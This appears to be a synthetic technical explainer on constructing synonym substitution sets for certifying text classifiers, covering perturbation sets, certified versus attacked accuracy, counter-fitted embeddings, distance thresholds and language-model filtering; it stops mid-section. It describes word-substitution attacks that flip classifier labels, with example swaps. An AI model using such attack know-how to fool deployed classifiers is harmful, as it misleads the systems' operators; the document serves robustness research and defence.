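# Building synonym substitution sets for certifying the robustness of text classifiers

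## What a perturbation set is and what a certificate over it says

A synonym substitution set lists the words that may replace a given word when testing or trying to prove a text classifier's robustness. A text classifier is a program that assigns one of a fixed number of labels to a text, such as "positive" or "negative" to a film review. Most current classifiers are neural networks, and a network's label for a text can change when one word is replaced with a near-synonym, even if a human reader would hardly notice the difference. A certificate of robustness is a proof that no combination of the allowed substitutions changes the classifier's label for a particular text.

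The weakness comes from the way words enter the network. The network's first step turns each word into a word embedding, a vector of typically a few hundred numbers. Words that occur in similar contexts have similar but not identical vectors, and a small difference at the input can grow from layer to layer until it changes the predicted label. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, give an example from IMDB, a standard collection of film reviews. An ordinarily trained network correctly labelled a review containing the words "I've finally found a movie worse than" as negative, but labelled it positive when "found" was replaced with "discovered".

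Work on certificates against synonym swaps mostly builds on an attack from *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma et al., 2018). The attacker sees only the classifier's outputs and replaces words with neighbours from an embedding space. The attack flipped the label of 97% of the reviews it tried, changing 14.7% of the words on average. A successful attack proves that a classifier is fragile, but the search can also miss weaknesses that exist. Ruling those out requires an exact definition of which altered texts count.

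### The perturbation set and robust accuracy

Let x be a text with words x₁, x₂, …, x_L. For each position i, the substitution set S(x,i) contains the words allowed at that position, always including the original word xᵢ. The perturbation set B(x) contains every text that takes one word from S(x,i) at each position:

B(x) = { x′ : x′ᵢ ∈ S(x,i) for every i from 1 to L }

Jia and colleagues use this definition, and it has hardly changed since. Every text in B(x) has as many words as x, and the set excludes insertions, deletions and changes of word order. Positions are independent, so a word allowed at position 3 stays allowed whatever happens at position 7. A position where S(x,i) contains only xᵢ cannot change, which gives a simple way to protect part of an input. In the inference task that Jia and colleagues study, the classifier compares a premise with a hypothesis and the attacker may alter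 only the hypothesis, so every word of the premise is protected this way.

A classifier f is robust at x if f(x′) equals the true label y for every x′ in B(x). Robust accuracy is the share of test texts at which this holds:

RA(f, B) = (number of test pairs (x, y) with f(x′) = y for every x′ ∈ B(x)) / (number of test pairs)

The condition refers to the true label, so a text that f misclassifies counts as a failure even if f gives the same wrong label to every text in B(x). Because B(x) includes x itself, robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, which is the accuracy on unaltered texts.

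B(x) is usually too large for robust accuracy to be measured by running the classifier on every member. The number of members is the product of the sizes of the sets S(x,i), and for IMDB reviews Jia and colleagues report a median of 10³¹ and a maximum of 10²⁷¹. At a billion texts per second, checking the median review would take about 300 trillion years. Even modest synonym lists produce sets this large, since 33 positions with eight substitutes each give 9³³ texts, or about 3 × 10³¹.

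Enumeration works for short texts when only a few words may change at once. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) used single sentences from film reviews in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*. Their largest perturbation set had 49 members with one substitution allowed, 674 with two and 5,136 with three. They could therefore compute robust accuracy exactly, and their results are a rare check on the estimates that other studies have to rely on.

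### Bounding robust accuracy from both sides

When the set is too large to enumerate, researchers trap robust accuracy between two numbers that they can measure:

certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

Accuracy under attack is the share of test texts that the classifier still labels correctly after a search for harmful substitutions, for example by a genetic algorithm. Every failure the search finds is real, but it may miss others, so this number can overestimate robustness. Certified accuracy is the share of test texts for which a proof shows that the label stays correct across the whole perturbation set. The proof may come from interval bound propagation (IBP), which computes a lower and an upper limit for every value in the network from input to output, or from randomized smoothing, which classifies many random variants of a text and derives a guarantee from the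 vote. Either method may fail to find a proof for some robust texts, so certified accuracy can underestimate robustness.

A classifier's robust accuracy lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack, and the size of that gap depends on the classifier. Jia and colleagues trained a convolutional network so that IBP would succeed on it. On 1,000 test reviews, its certified accuracy was 74.2% and its accuracy under a genetic attack was 75.0%, so its robust accuracy on those reviews is known to within a percentage point. When they instead trained the same kind of network on randomly altered copies of reviews, the two figures were 0.3% and 35.2%, and the robust accuracy could be anywhere between them. They note that a stronger attack might lower the upper figure, or the limits IBP computes might be too loose.

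Exact figures from Huang and colleagues show how much accuracy under attack can overstate robustness. One experiment allowed up to three keyboard typos, which produced perturbation sets with as many as 1.4 million members. A network trained on adversarial examples kept 74.9% accuracy under attack, but its exact robust accuracy was 25.8%. With synonym swaps, which produced much smaller sets, the corresponding figures were 76.8% and 74.6%. Even there the attack missed some simple cases, such as a sentence whose label flipped when "gives" replaced "provides". Two settings are too few to establish a general rule, but they suggest that attack figures become less reliable as the set grows. The sets for IMDB reviews are more than twenty orders of magnitude larger than either of these.

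Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy over the perturbation set B(x) only if the attack searches within B(x). An attack that uses other words may change the classifier's label with a text outside B(x), so the measured accuracy can fall below the robust accuracy. The accuracy should also be calculated over all test texts. Alzantot and colleagues attacked only reviews that the classifier had labelled correctly, which is sensible for measuring an attack's success rate but overstates the classifier's accuracy, because it leaves out the texts that the classifier had already got wrong.

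Both problems occur in *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026), a defence that penalises sharp changes in a network's output. Its substitution set contains a word's eight nearest neighbours within a fixed distance in an embedding space, but two of the three attacks take their substitutes from WordNet, a dictionary of synonym groups, and HowNet, which breaks words down into units of meaning, respectively. The reported accuracy under attack also covers only texts that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack, which is why one network on IMDB has 92.3% accuracy under attack but 79.4% clean accuracy. Multiplying the two gives an accuracy under attack of roughly 73% on all reviews, which is the figure to compare with other papers' results.

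The word "certified" also needs checking, because papers sometimes use it for accuracy under a specific attack, which is not a lower bound on robust accuracy. Bouri and colleagues (2026) give 90.7% as a certified robust accuracy in their introduction, but list the same figure in their results as accuracy under the HowNet attack. An earlier paper, Bouri and Saoud (2025), *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, reports 84.3% "certified robust accuracy" on IMDB, about 16.7 points above IBP. The 2026 paper lists the same 84.3%, and 67.6% for IBP, as accuracies under the HowNet attack.

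A certified accuracy is valid only if the proof covers every member of the perturbation set and applies to the classifier that people will use. With randomized smoothing, the guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, which takes a vote over the network's predictions on random variants of the input, but does not extend to the network itself. Because the guarantee is based on a sample of these variants, it holds only at a stated level of statistical significance, such as the 1% that Ye, Gong and Liu (2020) give as an example in *SAFER*.

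Most proofs assume that the network computes with exact real numbers, but real hardware rounds. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, prove that bounds which hold for the exact network, including those from interval methods, may fail for the deployed one. The practical risk seems small for honestly trained networks, at least on the evidence from images. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a certifier that works by bounding how fast a network's output can change. At the usual perturbation sizes, a search found no false certificates for test images on three naturally trained networks. Murray then altered the weights of one network to magnify its rounding errors, and the search refuted 24 of 9,549 certificates. Rounding is therefore a concern for someone who certifies a text classifier from an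 untrusted supplier, but for most others the choice of perturbation set matters far more.

### Why the set carries the meaning of the result

A certificate covers only the texts in B(x). If S(x,i) contains "discovered" but not "unearthed", the certificate does not cover texts with "unearthed" at position i. If every S(x,i) contains only the original word, certified accuracy equals clean accuracy, and the certificate provides no evidence of robustness to substitutions. Certified accuracy therefore cannot be interpreted without a description of the substitution sets.

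Jia and colleagues had a milder version of this problem. Their substitutes came from an embedding space with a vocabulary of 50,000 words, and words outside it had no substitutes. Training for certified accuracy then rewards a network for basing its prediction on those words, because the modeled attacker cannot change them. Jia and colleagues grant that this is a valid way to reach high certified accuracy, but not a valid strategy for robustness in general. They deleted all such words from the reviews given to the network.

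Bouri and Saoud object more broadly that most certified defences assume the defender knows the attacker's synonym list, while real attackers can use any words they like. This is a fair complaint against anyone who presents a certificate as protection from all rewording. It doesn't invalidate the proof, and it applies equally to tests by attack, which also search a particular list. But it does mean that the choice of synonyms needs its own justification. A set that omits natural synonyms makes the guarantee too narrow, and one that includes words with a different meaning requires the classifier to ignore differences it should notice.

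For a fixed classifier f, enlarging the perturbation set from B to B′, with B(x) ⊆ B′(x) for every text x, also affects the score in a predictable direction.

If f is correct on all of B′(x), then f is correct on all of B(x). So every text that counts as robust over B′ also counts as robust over B, and RA(f, B′) ≤ RA(f, B).

Admitting more synonyms can thus only lower a classifier's robust accuracy or leave it unchanged. Two papers may report different robust accuracies for equally good classifiers simply because one used a stricter filter and so had shorter synonym lists. The same reasoning lets Huang and colleagues run their proof over a larger region that contains the perturbation set and is easier to handle, since whatever they verify there also holds for the set itself.

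The inequality applies only if the classifier stays fixed. A network retrained on the larger set may well do better on it than the old network did. The method of Ye and colleagues derives its random variants from the synonym table, so changing the table changes the smoothed classifier as well as the perturbation set. The inequality also does not extend to accuracy under attack, because a search with more options can miss failures it would have found with fewer.

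### The steps of construction and their notation

The builder first collects a neighbour set N(w) of candidate substitutes for each word w in the vocabulary. These are usually the nearest words in counter-fitted embeddings, which are word vectors adjusted after training to bring synonyms closer together and move antonyms apart. A distance threshold ρ excludes words too far from w. N(w) depends only on w, so the candidates are the same wherever w occurs.

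Next comes a filter that takes the sentence into account. A language model assigns a probability to a text, and a candidate survives at position i only if putting it there lowers the logarithm of that probability by no more than a threshold τ:

S(x,i) = {xᵢ} ∪ { w ∈ N(xᵢ) : log P(x with w at position i) ≥ log P(x) − τ }

The builder may then set a budget R, the largest number of words that can change at the same time. With a budget, the perturbation set becomes

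B(x) = { x′ : x′ᵢ ∈ S(x,i) for every i, and x′ᵢ ≠ xᵢ at no more than R positions }

Setting R = L removes the limit and restores the earlier definition. Certification comes last and takes the finished set as input. The candidates, the filter, the budget, and the choice of which parts of the input may change together make up the threat model, which is the full statement of what an attacker may do.

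The letter δ has at least three meanings in this literature. Alzantot and colleagues use it for the distance threshold ρ, which they set to 0.5. Jia and colleagues use it for the log-likelihood threshold τ, which they set to 5. Huang and colleagues use it for the budget R, as do Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020) in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*. *CluCERT* (2025) likewise reports certified accuracy "at level δ", where δ is a number of changed words. A "δ of 5" may therefore describe a loose language filter or a limit of five substitutions. The meaning of "perturbation set" also varies. Ye and colleagues use it for the words from which they draw their random variants, and call the attacker's options for each word a "synonym set".

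## Choosing candidate substitutes from word embeddings

A neighbour set N(w) rests on the idea that words with similar vectors have similar meanings. With ordinary word embeddings this is only partly true. GloVe, a widely used collection of embeddings, learns its vectors from counts of how often words appear near one another in a large body of text. Training looks for a vector v and a number b for each word w, and a vector c and a number e for each context word j, such that

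v_w · c_j + b_w + e_j ≈ log X(w, j)

where X(w, j) is the number of times j occurs near w. Suppose two words occur in the same company, so that their counts differ only by a constant factor because one word is more common. The number b absorbs that factor, and the two words end up with nearly the same vector.

Word embeddings can place antonyms close together because antonyms appear in similar contexts. For example, people write about expensive and inexpensive restaurants in almost identical sentences. In the GloVe vectors examined in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues, 2016), "cheaper" and "inexpensive" are among the five nearest neighbours of "expensive", and the nearest neighbour of "east" is "west". The vectors also mix similarity of meaning with association, so the word nearest to "British" is "American".

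If N("good"), the set of allowed substitutes for "good", contains "bad", the perturbation set of a positive film review can include negative reviews, and a certificate would require the classifier to label them positive.

### Counter-fitting

Counter-fitting repairs finished vectors with the help of lists of known synonyms and antonyms. It does not need the original body of text, and a run takes less than two minutes on a laptop. Mrkšić and colleagues work with the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Let v be the original vectors, v′ the adjusted ones, and [z]₊ the larger of z and 0. With the settings from the paper, the method minimises the sum of three costs, all with equal weight:

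- Antonym cost: Σ [cos(v′_u, v′_w)]₊ over all listed antonym pairs (u, w)
- Synonym cost: Σ (1 − cos(v′_u, v′_w)) over all listed synonym pairs (u, w)
- Preservation cost: Σ [cos(v_u, v_w) − cos(v′_u, v′_w)]₊ over all pairs (u, w) whose original cosine was at least 0.8

The antonym loss falls to zero once two antonyms are at right angles, so the method separates "expensive" from "inexpensive" without pushing their vectors in opposite directions. The synonym loss reaches zero only when two synonyms point in the same direction. The preservation loss rises when two words that started close together move apart, which protects the information the original vectors captured from text. It does not rise when words move closer together, so a word on neither list can move with its old neighbours. Gradient descent lowers the total loss over 20 passes.

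The synonym pairs come from the Paraphrase Database (PPDB), an automatically built collection of words and phrases with similar meanings. The antonym pairs come from PPDB and WordNet. Mrkšić and colleagues treat two words as antonyms if WordNet lists any of their senses as opposites, which errs on the side of separating words. They obtained 31,828 synonym pairs and 12,802 antonym pairs for a vocabulary of the 76,427 most frequent words in film subtitles.

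The average word belongs to only 0.83 synonym pairs, and since common words belong to several, many belong to none. *Post-Specialisation* (2018) describes this as the major limitation of methods that adjust word vectors using synonym and antonym lists, because they improve only the listed words and leave most words with their original vectors. An unlisted word may therefore still have its antonym as a close neighbour. The paper proposes a way to extend these methods to the whole vocabulary.

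Mrkšić and colleagues measured the effect of counter-fitting with SimLex-999, a set of word pairs that people had ranked by similarity of meaning alone. Counter-fitting raised the rank correlation between cosine similarity and the human ranking from 0.41 to 0.58 for GloVe, and from 0.69 to 0.74 for Paragram, a collection of vectors trained on PPDB. The average annotator's ranking has a correlation of 0.78 with the overall human ranking. Most of the gain came from antonyms. For Paragram, the WordNet antonyms alone gave 0.74, while the PPDB synonyms alone gave 0.68, slightly below the original 0.69, presumably because Paragram had already learned from PPDB.

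Words that are close together in the counter-fitted vectors are still not always synonyms. Counter-fitting corrected some of Paragram's worst errors, such as the high similarity between "south" and "north", and several of the corrected pairs were on neither list. But "dinner" and "breakfast" stayed too close, as did "girl" and "maid". After counter-fitting GloVe, the five nearest neighbours of "expensive" were "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford". The antonyms are gone, but "pricy" and "pricey" are spellings of the same word, and "afford" is a verb that cannot replace an adjective. The neighbours of "British" include "London" and "BBC".

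Anyone reproducing published substitution sets should check which vectors were used to build them. Mrkšić released the vectors that scored 0.74, which were made by counter-fitting Paragram, and the download script of Jia and colleagues fetches that file. But Alzantot and colleagues describe their vectors as counter-fitted GloVe. TextAttack, an open-source library of attacks on language classifiers by Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), uses the same label, but its function for loading "counterfitted GLOVE" vectors reads them from a folder called "paragramcf". Someone who followed the label and counter-fitted GloVe themselves would get different neighbours, from vectors that scored 0.58.

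### The nearest-neighbour rule

Mrkšić and colleagues designed counter-fitting for dialogue systems, such as one that helps a caller find a cheap restaurant. They treated every word within a certain radius of "cheap" as another way of saying it. Alzantot and colleagues used a similar rule for their attack and added a cap on the number of neighbours. It has since become the usual way to build N(w). For each word w in the vocabulary:

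1. Compute the distance from w to every other word in the counter-fitted space.
2. Keep the k nearest words, not counting w itself.
3. Remove every word whose distance from w is greater than ρ.
4. Store the remaining words as N(w), which may be empty.

Alzantot and colleagues take the eight nearest words (k = 8) within a distance of 0.5 (ρ = 0.5). Their attack never replaces common articles and prepositions such as "a" and "to". Jia and colleagues also take the eight nearest words within a distance limit.

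Steps 2 and 3 give the same result in either order, but the timing of any further clean-up matters. If the builder removes plurals and other inflected forms before step 2, the next-nearest words take their places, whereas removing them after step 3 only shortens the list. The resulting perturbation sets differ, so a description of the set should include when the clean-up was done.

The values of k and ρ are hard to justify by experiment. Mrkšić and colleagues could try several radii and keep the one that worked best in their dialogue system. Certified accuracy cannot be used this way, because a smaller set can only raise a fixed classifier's robust accuracy or leave it unchanged, so tuning ρ for the highest score would produce empty lists. The evidence for a threshold has to come from people's judgements of the substitutes, which a later section covers.

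The counter-fitted vectors only determine which words are substitutes. The networks of Jia and colleagues take ordinary GloVe vectors as input and pass them through a trained layer, and Alzantot and colleagues also keep the attacker's vectors separate from those of the classifier under attack. Researchers can therefore test very different classifiers on the same substitution set. Because the vectors are separate, ρ does not limit how far the classifier's input moves. Two words 0.3 apart in the counter-fitted space may be much further apart in the classifier's space, so a certification method has to look up the classifier's vector for every word in S(x,i).

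### What a threshold of 0.5 means

A threshold of 0.5 can limit either the distance between two vectors or the square of that distance, and the lists differ considerably. If u and v both have length 1, then

‖u − v‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − 2 u·v = 2 − 2 cos(u, v)

so every limit on distance corresponds to a limit on the cosine:

| Cut-off | Smallest cosine allowed | Largest squared distance | Largest distance |
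|---|---|---|---|
| Distance 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Cosine 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.632 |
| Squared distance 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.707 |
| Cosine 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The conversion also explains why Alzantot and colleagues saw no noticeable improvement when they tried cosine instead of Euclidean distance. For vectors of length 1, both measures rank neighbours in the same order.

Alzantot and colleagues describe their limit of 0.5 as a Euclidean distance, which would mean a cosine of at least 0.875. TextAttack's code applies the limit to the squared distance instead. Its version of the attack by Jia and colleagues sets a parameter called max_mse_dist to 0.5 and compares it with the sum of the squared differences between the two vectors, although a code comment and the documentation of the distance check both describe the limit as a Euclidean distance. Despite the "mse" in the parameter's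 name, the code does not divide the sum by the number of dimensions to get a mean squared error. If it did, the limit would exclude nothing, since the mean squared difference between two vectors of length 1 in 300 dimensions is at most 4/300, or about 0.013.

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives the genetic attack's threshold as a cosine of 0.75, which is consistent with a squared distance of 0.5. The paper contrasts this with TextFooler, another synonym attack, which uses a much looser cosine threshold of 0.5. The OpenAttack library uses the same kind of vectors, with up to 50 neighbours and a default threshold of 0.5, which its documentation describes as a Euclidean distance. A "threshold of 0.5" may therefore mean a minimum cosine of 0.875 if it refers to Euclidean distance, 0.75 if it refers to squared distance, or 0.5 if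 it refers to the cosine itself.

Jia and colleagues do not state their distance limit in the paper, but they published the finished neighbour list. A builder can compute the distance between each word and its listed neighbours and find the largest. A maximum just under 0.5 would suggest that the distance was limited to 0.5, while a maximum just under 0.71 would suggest that the squared distance was limited to 0.5.

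All of these conversions require vectors of length 1. Morris and colleagues say that counter-fitted vectors typically have this length, but counter-fitting does not ensure it, because all three terms in its objective function depend only on the angles between vectors. Two vectors that point in the same direction but have lengths 1 and 2 have a cosine of 1 and a distance of 1, so any cosine limit would accept the pair, while a distance limit of 0.5 would reject it. A builder should therefore check the lengths in the file before converting.

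Two teams that both report "k = 8, ρ = 0.5" may have tested against different substitution sets if one applied ρ to the Euclidean distance between word vectors and the other applied it to the squared distance. For unit-length vectors, the first limit requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.875, and the second requires at least 0.75. With k fixed at 8, the lists for 0.75 contain every word in the lists for 0.875, and usually more, so the team that limited the squared distance faced the harder test.

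### Errors in the neighbour lists

Neighbour lists may not be symmetric, even though distance is, because each list is capped at eight words. Suppose that v is the closest word to w, at a distance of 0.4, but v has eight other words within 0.3. Then N(w) contains v, but N(v) does not contain w. The certificate for a review that uses w therefore covers replacing w with v, while the certificate for a review that uses v does not cover replacing v with w.

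Asymmetry is easy to detect by counting the listed pairs whose reverse is missing. A builder can add the missing entries, which gives some words more than eight neighbours, or keep only mutual neighbours, which shortens the lists. Dropping the cap and relying on ρ alone also makes the lists symmetric, but words in crowded parts of the space may have very many neighbours.

Mixed word senses do more damage to meaning. Each word has a single vector, even if it has several meanings, so the neighbours of one sense become substitutes for another. The randomly chosen attack examples in Jia and colleagues' paper include many cases. "Badly written" became "desperately written", which fits only the sense of "badly" in "badly needed". The "worst" of several short films became the "toughest", "bad" writing became "wicked" writing, and a character that viewers "can't get past" became one they "can't get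 last". All these swaps had passed a language-model filter, so a builder cannot rely on that next step to catch every such error. Looser thresholds allow worse errors. Morris and colleagues show TextFooler turning a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

Inflected forms of a word are close neighbours because they share most of their meaning. In the examples from Jia and colleagues, "voice acting" became "voices acting", "catch phrases" became "captures phrases", and "the three leads were" became "the three leads was". Comparing dictionary forms finds these pairs, since "voice" and "voices" have the same one.

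Removing every inflected form may go too far, though. Morris and colleagues found a review whose label flipped from negative to positive when "Skip the film" became "Skip the films". The meaning hardly changes, so a robust classifier should not change its prediction. A builder who wants to keep such cases can require substitutes to have the same part of speech and use the language model to check agreement. However, the inflected forms would then take up some of the eight places that real synonyms could have filled.

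Function words cause similar trouble when the builder does not exclude them. The same examples include "till" replaced with "unless" and "did" replaced with "am". The meanings of function words depend almost entirely on grammar, so listing substitutes for them is rarely useful.

### Linked words and missing neighbours

Jia and colleagues examined the idea of giving every word the same vector as its neighbours. A classifier could not then tell a text from any of its altered versions, so it would be robust by construction, without a separate proof. But since "good" must share a vector with "decent", and "decent" with its own neighbours, whole groups of linked words end up with the same vector.

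Their script treats each neighbour relation as a two-way link and groups together all words connected by a chain of links. Of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary, 19,122 fell into a single group, which included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". A classifier that used one vector for this whole group could not do sentiment analysis. Of the other 30,878 words, 24,389 had no neighbours and 6,489 were in smaller groups.

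| Position in the network of neighbours | Words | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| In the largest linked group | 19,122 | 38% |
| In smaller linked groups | 6,489 | 13% |
| No neighbours | 24,389 | 49% |

Although "good" and "bad" are in the same large group, "bad" is not an allowed substitute for "good". Each link in a chain may be reasonable while the ends are opposites, as in the invented chain "good", "decent", "passable", "mediocre", "poor", "bad". An attack can reach the far end of such a chain if it may replace the same position repeatedly. The attack by Alzantot and colleagues could do this because it looked up neighbours of the current word rather than the original one. Jia and colleagues fix all the substitutes relative to the original text and allow one replacement per position, so each word in an altered text is at most one link from the original word.

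With these chains, there is still no useful sentiment classifier that can be robust on every possible text under these lists. If we replace the last word of "The film was good" step by step along the invented chain, a useful classifier labels the first sentence positive and the last one negative, so its label changes between two neighbouring words. If the lists allow that swap, the classifier is not robust there. It can still be robust on most real reviews, which contain more evidence than a single borderline adjective. Ye and colleagues also use linked words, but to choose the random variants for their smoothed classifier, as the section on certification methods explains.

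The attacker can never change the 24,389 words that have no neighbours, which make up almost half of the vocabulary. Jia and colleagues delete out-of-vocabulary words from IMDB reviews so that a network cannot rely on unchangeable words, but they keep the vocabulary words that have no neighbours. A network can still rely on these words, and this may partly account for a high certified accuracy.

A builder can measure the effect by calculating the share of words in the test texts that have at least one substitute. This may be quite different from the share in the vocabulary, since a few common words make up much of any text. It would also be useful to delete or mask all words without substitutes and measure the classifier's accuracy. If, in the reverse test, the classifier stays accurate when it sees only words without substitutes, its certificates are weak evidence of how it handles synonyms.

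Deletion also has drawbacks. It becomes part of the classifier, so the certificate holds only if everyone who uses the classifier applies the deletion step too. An attacker can also effectively remove an important word by replacing it with one outside the vocabulary, such as a misspelling. The certificate doesn't cover the resulting texts because they aren't in the perturbation set.

Software also differs in how it handles unknown words. In Jia and colleagues' code, a word missing from the neighbour list has no substitutes. TextAttack's distance check accepts a swap by default if either word is missing from the embedding. This default makes no difference when the candidates come from the embedding itself, but it lets unchecked words through when the candidates come from elsewhere.

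### Other sources of candidates

Dictionaries, paraphrase collections and language models can also supply candidates. They differ in the words they cover and in the errors they tend to make:

| Source | Coverage | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted embeddings | A fixed vocabulary, with no neighbours for about half the words in the list of Jia and colleagues | Wrong senses, inflected forms, associated words |
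| WordNet | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs; little slang and few new words | Synonyms for rare senses; base forms that do not fit the grammar |
| HowNet | Words that experts have broken down into units of meaning | Different things of the same kind, which share the same units |
| PPDB | Many words and phrases, including inflected forms | Loosely related pairs from automatic extraction |
| Masked language model | Any position in any text | Antonyms and other words that fit the sentence but change its meaning |

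WordNet groups words by sense, so it separates the synonyms of "acting" in the theatre from those of "acting" in "acting president". This helps only if the builder first works out which sense a sentence uses. Collecting the synonyms of every sense mixes them together, just as using a single vector per word does.

HowNet describes words using units of meaning called sememes, and an attack can swap words that share them. This often yields more substitutes than strict synonymy, but the descriptions can be too coarse to distinguish similar things. For example, two kinds of fruit may have the same sememes without being synonyms.

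PPDB adds less to the usual embeddings than would be expected from its size, because the vectors Mrkšić released were already trained on PPDB, and counter-fitting then also used its synonym pairs. Using PPDB directly may still recover some pairs that lie beyond the threshold, but agreement between PPDB and these vectors is not independent evidence that two words are synonyms.

A masked language model, such as BERT, predicts a hidden word from the words around it. In "The acting was truly ___", it may suggest "good", "great" or "bad", because all three fit. As with GloVe, context alone does not separate synonyms from antonyms. The candidates also depend on the sentence, so the builder has to compute them separately for each position, always from the original text. If one replacement could change the candidates for the next, the positions would no longer be independent, and the perturbation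 set would not have the product form that most certification methods need.

The sources lead to noticeably different swaps. *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples* (2022) compares swaps made by people with those of four automatic attacks. TextFooler and the genetic attack use counter-fitted vectors, BAE uses a masked language model, and SememePSO uses HowNet. The distance in GloVe space between the original word and its substitute varied strongly with the attack (F(4, 6768) = 371.37, p < .001). This doesn't show which source gives the best synonyms, because the attacks also differ in their search methods and filters, and a small distance in GloVe space may equally indicate an antonym.

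One way to combine sources is to take candidates from one and check them with another, often counter-fitted vectors. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) lists the cosine similarity of these vectors as one of the common constraints on substitutes, alongside sentence-level similarity measures. This check can remove antonyms suggested by a masked model, provided that it rejects words that have no vector. Merging the candidates from several sources instead gives a broader guarantee, which partly addresses the objection that real attackers do not share the defender's synonym list. However, the merged set also contains the errors of every source.

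Large language models can write the lists directly. Given a whole sentence, such a model can identify that "acting" refers to a performance. Unlike a masked model, it can also be instructed to preserve the meaning, which should discourage antonyms. The same prompt may produce a different list the next time, so the builder needs to generate the lists once, save them, and publish them with the prompt and the model's version. The model also has to process every training text that needs sentence-specific substitutes, whereas N(w) is computed once for the whole vocabulary. One compromise is to use the model to clean up N(w) once, word by word, and leave the sentence-specific decisions to a later filter.

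### A worked example

The following example is invented, but it has the typical strengths and faults of a list from counter-fitted vectors. The text is "The acting was truly good", with the label "positive". Suppose that the nearest-neighbour rule gives these lists:

| Position | Word | Neighbour set N(w) | Choices, including the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The | none | 1 |
| 2 | acting | performing, interim | 3 |
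| 3 | was | none | 1 |
| 4 | truly | really, genuinely, actually | 4 |
| 5 | good | decent, nice, alright | 4 |

Before any filtering, S(x,i) contains the original word and everything in its neighbour set. The perturbation set therefore has 1 × 3 × 1 × 4 × 4 = 48 members, namely the original sentence and 47 altered versions. That is few enough to run a classifier on all of them.

Some of the altered versions are good paraphrases, such as "The acting was really nice". Others are weaker praise that a reader might hesitate to call positive, such as "The acting was actually alright". In 16 of the 48 sentences, "interim" replaces "acting", because the single vector for "acting" also reflects its use in phrases like "acting president". "The interim was truly good" makes little sense as a comment on a film, but the certificate has to cover it as long as "interim" stays in the list.

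## Filtering candidates with a language model

A neighbour set N(w) is the same in every sentence, so it includes words that fit only some of the sentences in which w occurs. For example, "odoriferous" can replace "sweet" in a description of a flower, but not of a film. In an example from *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues, 2020), an attack using WordNet synonyms turned a "smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" into an "impertinent odoriferous" one. The classifier's label changed from positive, with 99.9% confidence, to negative. To keep such sentences out of the perturbation set, whoever builds it has to check each candidate in its sentence, usually with a language model.

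### What a log-likelihood drop measures

The filter compares the probability of a passage before and after a substitution. Jia and colleagues don't score the whole text, only a window of W words on either side of the changed position. They allow word w at position i if w is in N(xᵢ) and

log P(xᵢ₋W, …, xᵢ₋₁, w, xᵢ₊₁, …, xᵢ₊W) ≥ log P(xᵢ₋W, …, xᵢ₊W) − τ

They set W = 6 and τ = 5, so the model reads at most 13 words at a time. With natural logarithms, the threshold is 5 nats, so the filter accepts a substitute if the new passage is at least 1/e⁵ (about 1/148) as probable as the original. The base matters when a builder switches software, because a threshold of 5 would mean a ratio of 1/32 in base 2 and 1/100,000 in base 10.

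A threshold of five nats is loose, so it removes words that fit badly but leaves many awkward phrases. The language model that Jia and colleagues use has a perplexity of 50.79 on One Billion Word, a standard collection of test text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per word, so that average is ln 50.79 ≈ 3.9 nats. The threshold therefore lets a substitution lower the score by more than an average word contributes in total.

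A typical language model predicts each word from the words before it, and the log-probability of a passage is the sum of these predictions. The words before position i contribute the same amount to both passages and cancel out. What remains of the drop D has two parts:

D(w, i) = [log P(xᵢ | words before) − log P(w | words before)] + [total fall in log-probability of the words after position i]

The first part compares how well w and the original word follow the preceding words, and the second measures how much harder the rest of the window becomes to predict. In the earlier example, "The interim was truly good", the first part may be too small to catch "interim", which is quite natural after "The". The second part is needed because "interim" makes "was truly good" harder to predict.

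Substitutes tend to be rarer than the words they replace, which causes part of the drop regardless of how well they fit. Mozes and colleagues measured this difference for attacks on the pretrained model RoBERTa, using natural logarithms of word counts in the classifier's training data. On IMDB, the words replaced by the genetic attack had a mean log frequency of 6.5, compared with 4.0 for the substitutes that occurred in the training data. This gap of 2.5 corresponds to a twelvefold difference in frequency. The gap was 3.2 for random WordNet synonyms, so it doesn't arise only from the attacker's search for harmful words.

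These counts come from film reviews rather than the language model's training text, so the comparison with τ is rough. Still, an average substitute may use up half of a 5-nat allowance just by being uncommon. This puts rare words with the right meaning at a disadvantage to common words with the wrong one. Subtracting each word's overall log frequency from its score could correct for this, leaving a measure of how much more likely the context makes the word. That would admit more rare synonyms and probably make the test harder. Mozes and colleagues found that attacks became much weaker when restricted to equally frequent substitutes, which they attributed to the smaller choice of candidates.

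### Ranking and thresholding

Alzantot and colleagues instead use a language model to rank the neighbours by how well they fit the context, and keep the best four (K = 4). Jia and colleagues later describe this filter as a threshold on the fall in log-likelihood, but the original paper describes a ranking.

| | Alzantot and colleagues | Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Keep the four best-scoring candidates | Keep every candidate with a drop of at most 5 nats |
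| Window radius | 1 word | 6 words |
| Text that provides the context | The current, already altered text | The original text |
| Repeated changes at one position | Allowed | Not allowed |

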